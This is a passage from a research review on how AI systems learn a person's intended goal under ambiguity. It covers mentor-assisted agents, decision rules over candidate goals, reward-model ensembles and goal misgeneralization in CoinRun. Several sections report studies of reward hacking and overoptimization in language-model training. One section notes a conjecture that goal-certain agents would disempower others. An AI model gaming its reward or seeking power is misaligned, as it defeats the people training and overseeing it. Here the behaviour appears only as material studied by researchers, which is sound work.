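Errors in the answers further increase the number needed. The formula Li and colleagues use requires 185 answers to estimate, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often Alice would choose the daytime flight. Halving the permitted error quadruples this number. For a goal that is a weighted sum of *d* features, *d* error-free observations are enough, but with noise, Li and colleagues' upper bound on the number needed grows roughly as *d*³/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error.

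Requiring complete certainty can force a learner to ask an extremely large number of questions. Suppose a person would accept only one exact combination of 20 yes-or-no features. A learner that guesses "no" until it sees that combination makes one mistake, while one that must be sure may have to say "I don't know" more than a million times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the certainty requirement excessively strong for this reason. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates it to a more flexible approach in which mistakes and abstentions each carry a penalty. "Knows what it knows" learning is roughly the case where the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an abstention. For most of Alice's purchases, an occasional mistake would be better than so many questions.

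Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, set a limit on the number of questions for a less demanding task, where the learner may choose its questions and only needs to be right with high probability. Their system first explores its environment without rewards. It then asks a person whether particular actions were good or bad. To pick each question, it considers pairs of reward functions that nearly agree on the cases it has already picked, and chooses the case where such a pair disagrees most. It can choose all its questions before seeing any answers.

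The number of questions that Kong and Yang prove sufficient grows roughly as

*H* · *d*² / Δ²

where *H* is the number of steps in the task and *d* measures the complexity of the possible reward functions. For weighted sums, *d* grows in proportion to the number of features, so twice as many features means about four times as many questions. Δ measures how much better than chance the person's answers are. It is 0.3 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 0.05 for someone who is right 55% of the time, which makes the limit 36 times higher for the second person.

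The limit on the number of questions doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to perfect the final behaviour must be. After that many questions, the system will very probably have correctly labelled every case it explored. In a small simulation, it needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best possible score, while a learner that didn't choose its questions needed about 200.

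However, the proof assumes that the person's answers beat chance by more than Δ in every case. This assumption may fail on edge cases, since people tend to be less consistent on hard choices, as in the kidney-allocation study. The proof also assumes that the true reward function is in the set that the system considers.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

These limits either allow a few minor mistakes or forbid mistakes altogether. An agent in charge of surgery or a vehicle needs a limit between these two, because a small departure from good practice may do no harm but a large one may be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often such an agent must ask.

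In one model, an agent faces *T* situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all *T* situations safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus its own.

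Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that knowledge transfers between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

Even with that assumption, their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as *T* grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The result holds even if each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the whole sequence in advance.

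The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000. Asking once in every section would prevent this. But however slowly the share of questions shrinks, the worst case can have so many sections that the agent never asks about most of them.

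What makes this case so hard is that the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern at all. The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy, meaning the rule by which the mentor picks an action in each situation, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One of two technical conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many arbitrary patterns of actions its policies can produce, and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region.
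- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, in which case an adversary may choose the situations freely.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of steps spent asking both approach zero as *T* grows. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and occasionally asks a question at random to update the weights. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the damage from each mistake.

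The result requires both assumptions. Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's behaviour could be fatal, and the paper shows that the agent can't avoid every departure even when the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class. The guarantee only compares the agent's performance with the mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect the situations they face later. Without help, such an agent could face the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high rewards forever, another leads to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. With a mentor, local generalization and a learnable class of policies, the agent's average reward shortfall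 per step approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The total shortfall can still grow, so this guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, in which the total added risk of catastrophe approaches zero.

The agent may also take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question over *T* steps shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would bring this limit down to about 3% when *n* is 1, but only to 53% when *n* is 10. Reaching 10% when *n* is 10 would take 10²² steps. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data would help, since their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

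They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and must judge perfectly how similar two situations are. Alice's assistant shows why this second requirement is hard to meet. If its measure of similarity included only price, duration and number of stops, the first overnight flight would look just like the daytime flights it already knew, and the assistant would buy the ticket without asking.

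An agent sometimes has nobody to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow its usual policy or do nothing, which always scores zero. Following the policy can gain at most 1 point per step but lose any amount. The policy is known to do well in one familiar situation, and its results change gradually as situations become less familiar.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on the first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting where the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step approaches zero. But an agent that does nothing never finds out what acting would have achieved.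 Liaw and Plaut also prove that when every situation is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that average loss approaches zero, and they conclude that the agent should never act in that case.

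## How an agent acts while its candidate goals disagree

Alice's assistant sometimes has to buy a ticket before it has identified her goal. She may be asleep, or answering a question may be more trouble for her than it would save. The assistant then needs a decision rule, a formula for choosing one action when several candidate goals remain.

### Four decision rules

The simplest rule picks the option with the best average, weighting each goal by its probability. The worst-case rule rates each option by the goal under which it does worst, then picks the option with the least bad rating. A penalty rule starts from the average and subtracts an amount that grows with the goals' disagreement about the option:

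score = average value − λ · variance of the value across goals

A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

The last rule uses regret, which is how much worse an option scores under a given goal than the best option for that goal. The agent picks the option whose largest regret across the candidate goals is smallest.

The table applies the average, worst-case and regret rules to the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime one. Goals A and B are equally likely, and only Goal B adds $3 to the cost of the overnight flight.

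| | $6 overnight | $8 daytime | Flight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under Goal A | $6 | $8 | |
| Cost under Goal B | $9 | $8 | |
| Average cost | $7.50 | $8.00 | Overnight |
| Worst cost | $9 | $8 | Daytime |
| Largest regret | $1 | $2 | Overnight |

Buying the overnight flight loses Alice $1 if she holds Goal B. Buying the daytime flight loses her $2 if she holds Goal A.

Only the averaging rule uses the probabilities, and it switches to the daytime flight once Goal B's probability passes two thirds. The worst-case rule would still buy the daytime flight if Goal B's probability were 1%, and the regret rule would still buy the overnight flight if it were 99%. These two rules are useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but they ignore useful information when the probabilities are good.

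### Putting the goals on one scale

All these rules compare numbers from different goals, so the results depend on how the goals' scales are aligned. Suppose Goal B also subtracts $3 from the cost of every flight. It still ranks the flights in the same order, but the overnight flight now costs $6 under Goal B and the daytime one $5. The worst costs become $6 for the overnight flight and $8 for the daytime one, so the worst-case rule switches to the overnight flight. The average and regret rules make the same choices as before because the $3 applies equally to both flights.

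Multiplying one goal's costs by a positive number, by contrast, can change the decision when a system combines several goals. If Goal B triples every cost, it still ranks the flights as before, but its costs become $27 for the overnight flight and $24 for the daytime one. The average is now $16.50 for the overnight flight and $16 for the daytime one, and the largest regrets are $3 and $2. Both rules switch to the daytime flight, as they would for any multiplier above two. If the system had only one goal, the multiplication would not change its decision.

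Alice's goals are measured in dollars, but learned reward functions often have no shared unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their worst-case planner needed a reference point, an outcome set to zero under every candidate goal. The choice of reference point can determine the decision. If the daytime flight is set to zero, the overnight flight is worth +$2 under Goal A and −$1 under Goal B, so the worst-case rule rejects it. If the overnight flight is set to zero, the daytime flight is worth −$2 under Goal A and +$1 under Goal B, so the rule rejects the daytime flight. The rule rejects any option that is worth less than the reference option under at least one candidate goal.

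Reward models trained on comparisons have the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median of the models' scores meaningless until the models share a zero point. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, recommend fitting a common scale on separate data and warn that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself make them safe to average.

### Caution on unfamiliar terrain

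Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on the problem that motivated inverse reward design, in which a robot encounters lava after training on maps without it. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, lava covered 5% of the ground. The robot sampled reward weightings from its posterior and planned the route with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. The researchers compared how often it entered lava with how often a robot that took the designer's formula literally did.

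Averaging the reward functions would have been little use here, because planning for their average is the same as planning for one function with the average weights. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, its average is zero, and the robot will drive straight across the lava.

The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one. It also coped when its two sensors disagreed about lava, by heading for a target that both recognized. In a harder test, the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 numbers for each square of ground. The designer fitted a reward formula to 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava when the formula used the raw numbers. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to name the terrain, because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

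Two details of the planner made a large difference. The first was that it worked better when it took the worst case separately for each step rather than once for the whole route. The whole-route version needs a single sampled weighting that scores every dangerous terrain badly, while the step-by-step version can use a different weighting for each. This makes the step-by-step version more pessimistic, since a route's total can be lower than any one candidate goal would give it. The second detail was the reference point. The average mix of features from training worked best, probably because the test maps still offered routes much like the training ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

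The method's main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would fix this.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines risk-averse planning with active learning. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches. For each batch, it chooses a set of scoring formulas, as in Active Inverse Reward Design, and asks which works best in each environment. Between batches, it acts cautiously on what it has learned so far.

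In simulated 12 by 12 grids, the agent identified the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. When it asked about only one environment, it came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the function. In another test, each new batch introduced features missing from earlier ones, and the agent needed about 40 answers. A program that knew the true reward function supplied all the answers, so the agent would probably need more answers if they came from people.

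Liampas also compared cautious rules, testing the worst-case rule with 10 and 100 sampled reward functions and the penalty rule with variance multipliers of 1 and 100. The penalty rule with a multiplier of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. But while the agent was still unsure of its goal, even this version took very safe routes and earned much less reward than a planner that used the average. The gap closed only when the answers had left little doubt about the goal, and by then the average was also safe to use. Liampas measured safety by how much a route's reward varied across the candidate goals, not by disasters avoided, so the experiment shows the reward lost through caution more clearly than the benefit.

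### Reward-model ensembles and overoptimization

Developers of language models face the same choice between rules when they train a model against several reward models. The danger is overoptimization, in which a reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, while the quality people would see rises at first and then falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimization. To save the cost of human judges, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality and trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. They compared three ways to combine the ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance.

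One test was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. With *n* as high as 12,500, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case and penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the average.

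In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance fell.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion later that year, using human preference data. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members rewarded some of the same faults, such as turning answers into lists. The cautious rules also lost most of their advantage, as averaging the members' scores usually worked best or nearly so, and using the lowest score was generally worse. The difference in data probably explains much of this, since Coste and colleagues' label errors were random, whereas human preferences can contain consistent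 quirks that every reward model learns.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the amount of hacking a study detects depends on which model is the judge. They detected less hacking with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles than with a language model not trained on those data. Studies that evaluate an ensemble using a judge trained on the same data may therefore underestimate hacking.

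Theory from 2026 explains why the cautious rules add so little when errors are shared. Afrin and Shihab consider *J* judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² · [1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*

The error variance that remains after averaging and the variance between judges always add up to σ², the error variance of a single judge. With five judges and a correlation of 0.8, averaging leaves 84% of the error variance in place, and disagreement reflects only the other 16%. A penalty for disagreement therefore applies mostly to errors that averaging already reduces and doesn't address the errors that remain.

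No formula can correct an error that all the judges share by using their scores alone. If an answer is one point worse than assumed, and every judge overrates it by one point more than assumed, the scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error requires outside evidence or extra assumptions. A person's answer to a well-chosen question is one source of such evidence.

They also ran a small test in which a weak language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and an ensemble of five judges picked one attempt per problem. The average rule picked a correct attempt for 12 problems, the worst-case and penalty rules for 13, and the judge that had looked best beforehand for 9. A perfect judge would have picked a correct attempt for 44. The differences between the rules are small enough to be chance, though the five judges together beat individual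 judges on average.

Errors that all the reward models share do more damage the harder a developer optimizes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse training that maximizes a score minus λ times the model's drift from its original behaviour (this λ is separate from the one in the penalty rule). In the ideal result, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(score/λ), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If every reward model overrates lists by one point, the odds of a list over an equally good paragraph are multiplied by about 7 when λ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

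Other recent work applies caution differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales down an action's value as uncertainty grows, instead of subtracting a fixed multiple of the uncertainty. Its measure of uncertainty includes ambiguity in simulated human feedback as well as disagreement within the ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features are unusual for the model's original behaviour. This could catch some errors that all the ensemble members share, since a model that suddenly writes half its answers as lists has departed far from that behaviour. It could also discourage real improvements, for the same reason that the cautious robot avoids gold.

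Developers can also save computation by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. *UMM-RM* reports that this improves reliability on unfamiliar data. But merging removes the disagreement between the models, so the merged model can't support a worst-case rule or show which questions to ask.

Caution in one stage of training can backfire in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained conservatively on fixed data later did more reward hacking when they continued to learn from new answers. That later training maximized the ensemble's average, and the models quickly found answers that exploited flaws in some members but not others.

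### Hedging instead of identifying one goal

A system can sometimes act well without finding out which candidate goal is right. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, argues for hedging across the reward functions that fit a person's feedback. Human data are noisy and ambiguous, so singling out one function may take many questions or be impossible. Brown would have the system ask for more input when it is too uncertain to know how to behave.

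A hedge is easy to find if the options include a good compromise. Suppose a $7 nonstop daytime flight is also on sale. It costs $7 under both goals, which beats the overnight flight's average of $7.50 and its worst case of $9. Its largest regret is $1, against $2 for the overnight flight. The daytime flight is therefore the best choice under the average, worst-case and regret rules, and the assistant can buy the ticket without knowing how Alice feels about night flights. Asking her first would still save 50 cents on average, so hedging is better only if she would pay more than that to avoid the question. The "prudent" ACE agent in the next section hedges between two goals in a video game.

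Brown's argument assumes that a person has an intent, even if the system can't pin it down. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for uncertain objectives on the ground that no single objective may be acceptable. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One such theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four plausible principles:

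1. Take a population in which everyone is equally and extremely happy. Making them all happier, and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, does not make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even when everyone's welfare is only slightly above that of the added people.
3. Making everyone in that equal population a little happier is an improvement.
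4. Some extremely happy population is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low welfare.

The first three steps lead from the happy population in the fourth principle to a better population in which everyone has very low welfare. But under the fourth principle, the original population is at least as good. The comparisons form a circle, so no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four principles.

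Eckersley thinks this matters for AI systems that affect many lives, such as those that allocate medical resources. A system with an ordinary objective function ranks every outcome, so it must violate at least one of the principles. Learning the function from people does not help, because their answers to pairwise questions contain the same conflicts. Some philosophers respond by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people still disagree about it.

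The proposed alternative is to build in uncertainty. One version lets the system leave comparisons undecided. It must leave at least two in the circle undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. A second version assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one principle, so the principles' chances of being violated add up to at least 1. With *n* principles, at least one must therefore have a chance of 1/*n* or more, which is 25% for the four principles above.

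Only some decision rules preserve this kind of uncertainty. The average, worst-case and penalty rules each give every outcome a single score, which produces a complete ranking, so the impossibility theorem applies again. Eckersley suggests rules that avoid this. One chooses at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. Another takes the option most likely to be best only if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Under the second rule, Alice's assistant would ask, because Goals A and B are equally likely. A system that must act while a comparison is undecided can wait, ask, pick at random or keep looking for a clearer option, but Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal.

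Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley proves neither claim. The argument about fully updated deference gives a reason to doubt the second, since an agent that averages over its remaining goals acts just like one with a single fixed goal.

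### When caution paralyses an agent

The worst-case rule is vulnerable to a single absurd candidate. Suppose the trip is worth $50 to Alice, so the $8 daytime flight leaves her $42 better off than staying at home. The assistant holds 100 equally likely goals, and 99 of them assign the flight this value. The last one, left over from a quirk in the data, adds a $500 penalty for flying on an odd-numbered date. On such a date, the flight's worst case is a loss of $458, so the assistant buys nothing. It also buys nothing under the regret rule, because the largest regret is $458 for flying and only $42 for staying. If it used the average, it would still buy the flight, which comes out $37 ahead. But if the penalty were $5,000, it would buy nothing under the average either.

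Large ensembles make this more likely. If 1% of the posterior consists of absurd goals, a sample of 10 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. Adding candidates to cover more edge cases therefore also makes a worst-case agent more cautious. Liampas calls the result "blindness to success", and the simulated agent tended to stay near its starting point under the most cautious settings.

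The penalty rule can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than doing nothing. Suppose one option loses 10 points under each of two goals, while another gains nothing under one goal and 20 points under the other. Both goals favour the second option, but its average is 10 and its variance is 100, so with λ = 1 it scores −90. The first option has no variance and scores −10, so the agent chooses it. Liampas raises the same concern, that an agent with a large enough penalty might prefer a harmful action because it is sure of the result.

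Designers can limit these failures by capping how much any one goal can count, or by dropping goals below some probability. However, a goal that looks absurd may be the only one that covers a danger the designer forgot, and a cutoff would remove it along with the nonsense. Designers can't always distinguish the two by probability, so it often helps to ask a person, as Alice needs only a few seconds to say that she doesn't care about odd-numbered dates.

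## Tests on tasks where two goals fit the training data

Researchers can test these methods by creating the ambiguity themselves. They train a system on examples that fit two goals equally well, then put it in situations where the goals require different behaviour and count how often it pursues the intended goal. The best-known test uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

### The coin at the end of the level

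In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. A program generates every level, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

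The goal "go to the wall" also fits the training levels. To separate it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. However, the agent's critic, which estimates how promising each situation is, gave its highest scores just before the wall, and its scores were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So the agent's behaviour matched "go right" while its critic matched "go to the wall", and a designer listing candidate goals for CoinRun might easily have left out one of these proxies.

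In another of their games, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training data don't determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so a person has to specify which was intended.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably. But a designer has to realize that the coin's position matters before making this change. Alice similarly left out overnight flights because she hadn't thought of them.

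### Two candidate goals and one answer

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a method that looks for the second goal itself. They call it ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, mostly by moving right, and stored what it saw during the first 50 steps. It received no rewards there.
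3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One matched "go right" and the other matched "get the coin".
4. A person would see one picture that scored highly under each function and pick the correct one, which takes a single bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

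A "prudent" version skipped the question and maximized the average of the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues compared both versions with a standard agent and with a fixed policy that only moved and jumped to the right. The table shows how often each got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Lead over the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rightward policy | 55.50% | |
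| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The paper describes the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares how far each agent beat the fixed policy, which was 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard agent. Measuring it this way is reasonable because an agent that only goes right still runs into the coin in more than half the levels. But the ACE agent got the coin in only 21% more levels than the standard agent, and it still failed to get it in 28% of all levels.

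The comparison also favours ACE because its agent explored and trained on levels with moved coins, while the standard agent saw none before the test. Some of the improvement may come from this practice. An agent that practised going right on the same levels would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one. The comparison between the two ACE agents better shows the value of asking. The human's choice added about 6 points, roughly as much as the prudent agent gained over the standard one without asking.

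Other researchers could not check how ACE found its two reward functions, because the paper calls the algorithm proprietary and doesn't explain that step. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked for Aligned AI, the company behind the algorithm. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later described a method called ACE for classifying images and text. The method learns several concepts that fit the training data but differ on new inputs, and is related to the diversified ensembles of Lee and colleagues. Other researchers can therefore examine the general idea, although classifying images is a different problem from acting in a game.

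### An agent that asks too late

An agent without a list of goals can also ask for help whenever it is unsure what to do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained an agent with the coin on the right. When it asked for help in a level with a moved coin, an expert chose its action for that one step. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. The first agent did not learn from the help.

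Trinh and colleagues tried five signals of uncertainty, such as the probability of the agent's most likely action. All were calculated from the probabilities or raw scores the agent gave to its possible actions. The agent asked for help when the signal crossed a threshold based on the signal's values in training. Because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications, they did not put a price on each request. Instead, they varied the thresholds and compared methods that asked equally often, over 1,000 levels.

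With any of the five uncertainty signals, the agent did better than if it never asked for help, even when it asked rarely. But an agent that asked at random moments did significantly better than one using any of the signals. The agent using the signals mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and the level had failed to end. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the only change from training.

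The researchers then tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, which learns to pack familiar observations into a small region and rates observations as stranger the farther they fall from its centre. One version used the image on the screen, and another used the agent's internal state (the numbers in a late layer of its neural network). The internal-state version did better than the five signals, but only about as well as random asking. The image version was barely better than the signals.

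Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it spreads requests over the whole level. For example, an agent that spends ten steps near the coin and asks at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once during those ten, while an agent that asks only at the far wall has no chance of asking near the coin.

### Why the agent didn't notice the coin

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. One took the screen image as input, and the other took only the agent's internal state. Both did far better than asking at random, and even better than the expert playing alone. A designer couldn't train policies this way in practice, because they wouldn't have the test situations in advance.

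| What the policy saw | Steps with a request when the coin was present | When the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image on the screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal state | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the image asked about the coin, while the other policy tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. This was still a good strategy, because many coins lay on ledges and the agent was likely to jump over them.

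Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. During training, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so the agent could earn every reward without tracking it. Signals calculated from that state therefore couldn't react to the coin. Heads on a frozen language model have the same limitation. The theorems on asking a mentor assume that an agent can judge how similar two situations are, which this agent evidently could not do.

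The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. A policy may ignore information that is present in the internal state but hard to extract, so a more direct test would be to train a small classifier to read the coin's position from that state. Langosco and colleagues found that their critic's scores hardly depended on the coin, which partly supports the diagnosis. But when they mapped which parts of the image most affected those scores, the map highlighted the coin somewhat, as well as the wall, so that network may have kept some information about the coin.

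Another, simpler reason to expect the five signals to fail is that they measure doubt about what to do next, and an agent whose goal is to go right has little doubt as it passes the coin. Two candidate goals would call for different actions at that point, because "get the coin" means stopping there and "go right" means carrying on. Training several agents from different random seeds would probably not produce one that pursues the coin, since Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behaviour across seeds.

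Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, had already tried an ensemble of five agents in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only danger. The coin stayed on the right, so they were testing skill and not the choice of goal. Letting the agents vote, or averaging their preferences, did not clearly reduce the number of falls into lava. The researchers then tested whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall and call for human help. Their alarm used the score

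*U* = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of how well things are going, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and α and β are adjustable weights. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, including σ made it easier to predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

One step is very little warning in CoinRun. An agent that has jumped towards lava can't change course in mid-air, so a supervisor would need the alarm before the jump. In a simpler grid world, where lava was dangerous only to an agent about to step onto it, Kenton and colleagues did reduce disasters significantly by averaging nine agents and by adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves.

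### Random asking in other tasks

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of asking for help on a much wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, is named after "yield and request control", the decision about when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back. The benchmark covers three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. In each, an agent trains under familiar conditions and then faces harder or unfamiliar ones with a simulated expert available. Each step under the expert's control lowers the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step, and the final score combines results for several values of that fraction.

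The researchers evaluated more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods. No method came first in more than three of the 19 tasks. Asking at random was surprisingly strong, beating more sophisticated methods in several tasks. The results agreed less with Trinh and colleagues' ranking of the other methods. In the moved-coin test, the anomaly detector did better than the uncertainty signals, but in YRC-Bench the signals did significantly better than the detector in 10 of the 19 tasks.

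Even an agent that asks for help at random needs a rate at which to ask, and the expert is not available before the test to help set it. Danesh and colleagues therefore tuned the methods by having the fully trained agent act as the expert for a deliberately undertrained copy of itself. Methods tuned this way produced the best result in 14 of the 19 tasks.

The benchmark also includes policies trained under the test conditions, to show what is achievable. These did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 of the 19 tasks. In 15 tasks, they did better when they could see the raw observations than when they saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This fits Trinh and colleagues' diagnosis. Danesh and colleagues think an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about when it needs help.

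However, YRC-Bench mostly tests whether an agent can recognize its lack of skill. Its version of CoinRun moves from easy levels to hard ones and doesn't separate the coin from the right-hand wall. The experts supply actions and don't answer questions about goals. The success of random requests in these tasks is therefore a reason for caution about uncertainty signals, but it is weaker evidence about whether a system with two candidate goals should choose its questions at random.

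### Models that can already tell the features apart

If an agent ignores whatever its reward doesn't require, one remedy is to start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to recognize many things. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested whether these models are better at choosing which examples to have labeled.

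Each of their models trained on a few labelled examples, then selected the unlabelled ones where it had least confidence in its top answer. Once these were labelled, it retrained and repeated the process. The models did not keep a set of candidate goals. One task used bird pictures like those in the DivDis tests, except that 5% of the birds appeared against a mismatched background. The table compares this method with labelling the same number of randomly chosen examples.

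| Task | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 11% | 5 times fewer |
| Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9% | 1.8 times fewer |
| Whether a photograph contains a person | 2% | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1% | 1.3 times fewer |

The bird model selected mismatched pictures, such as a landbird over water, far more often than random choice would, without any indication that backgrounds mattered. Most of its gain came from those pictures. In further tests, its advantage over random choice grew as mismatched pictures became rarer. This is encouraging for edge cases, where random choice is unlikely to find the right example.

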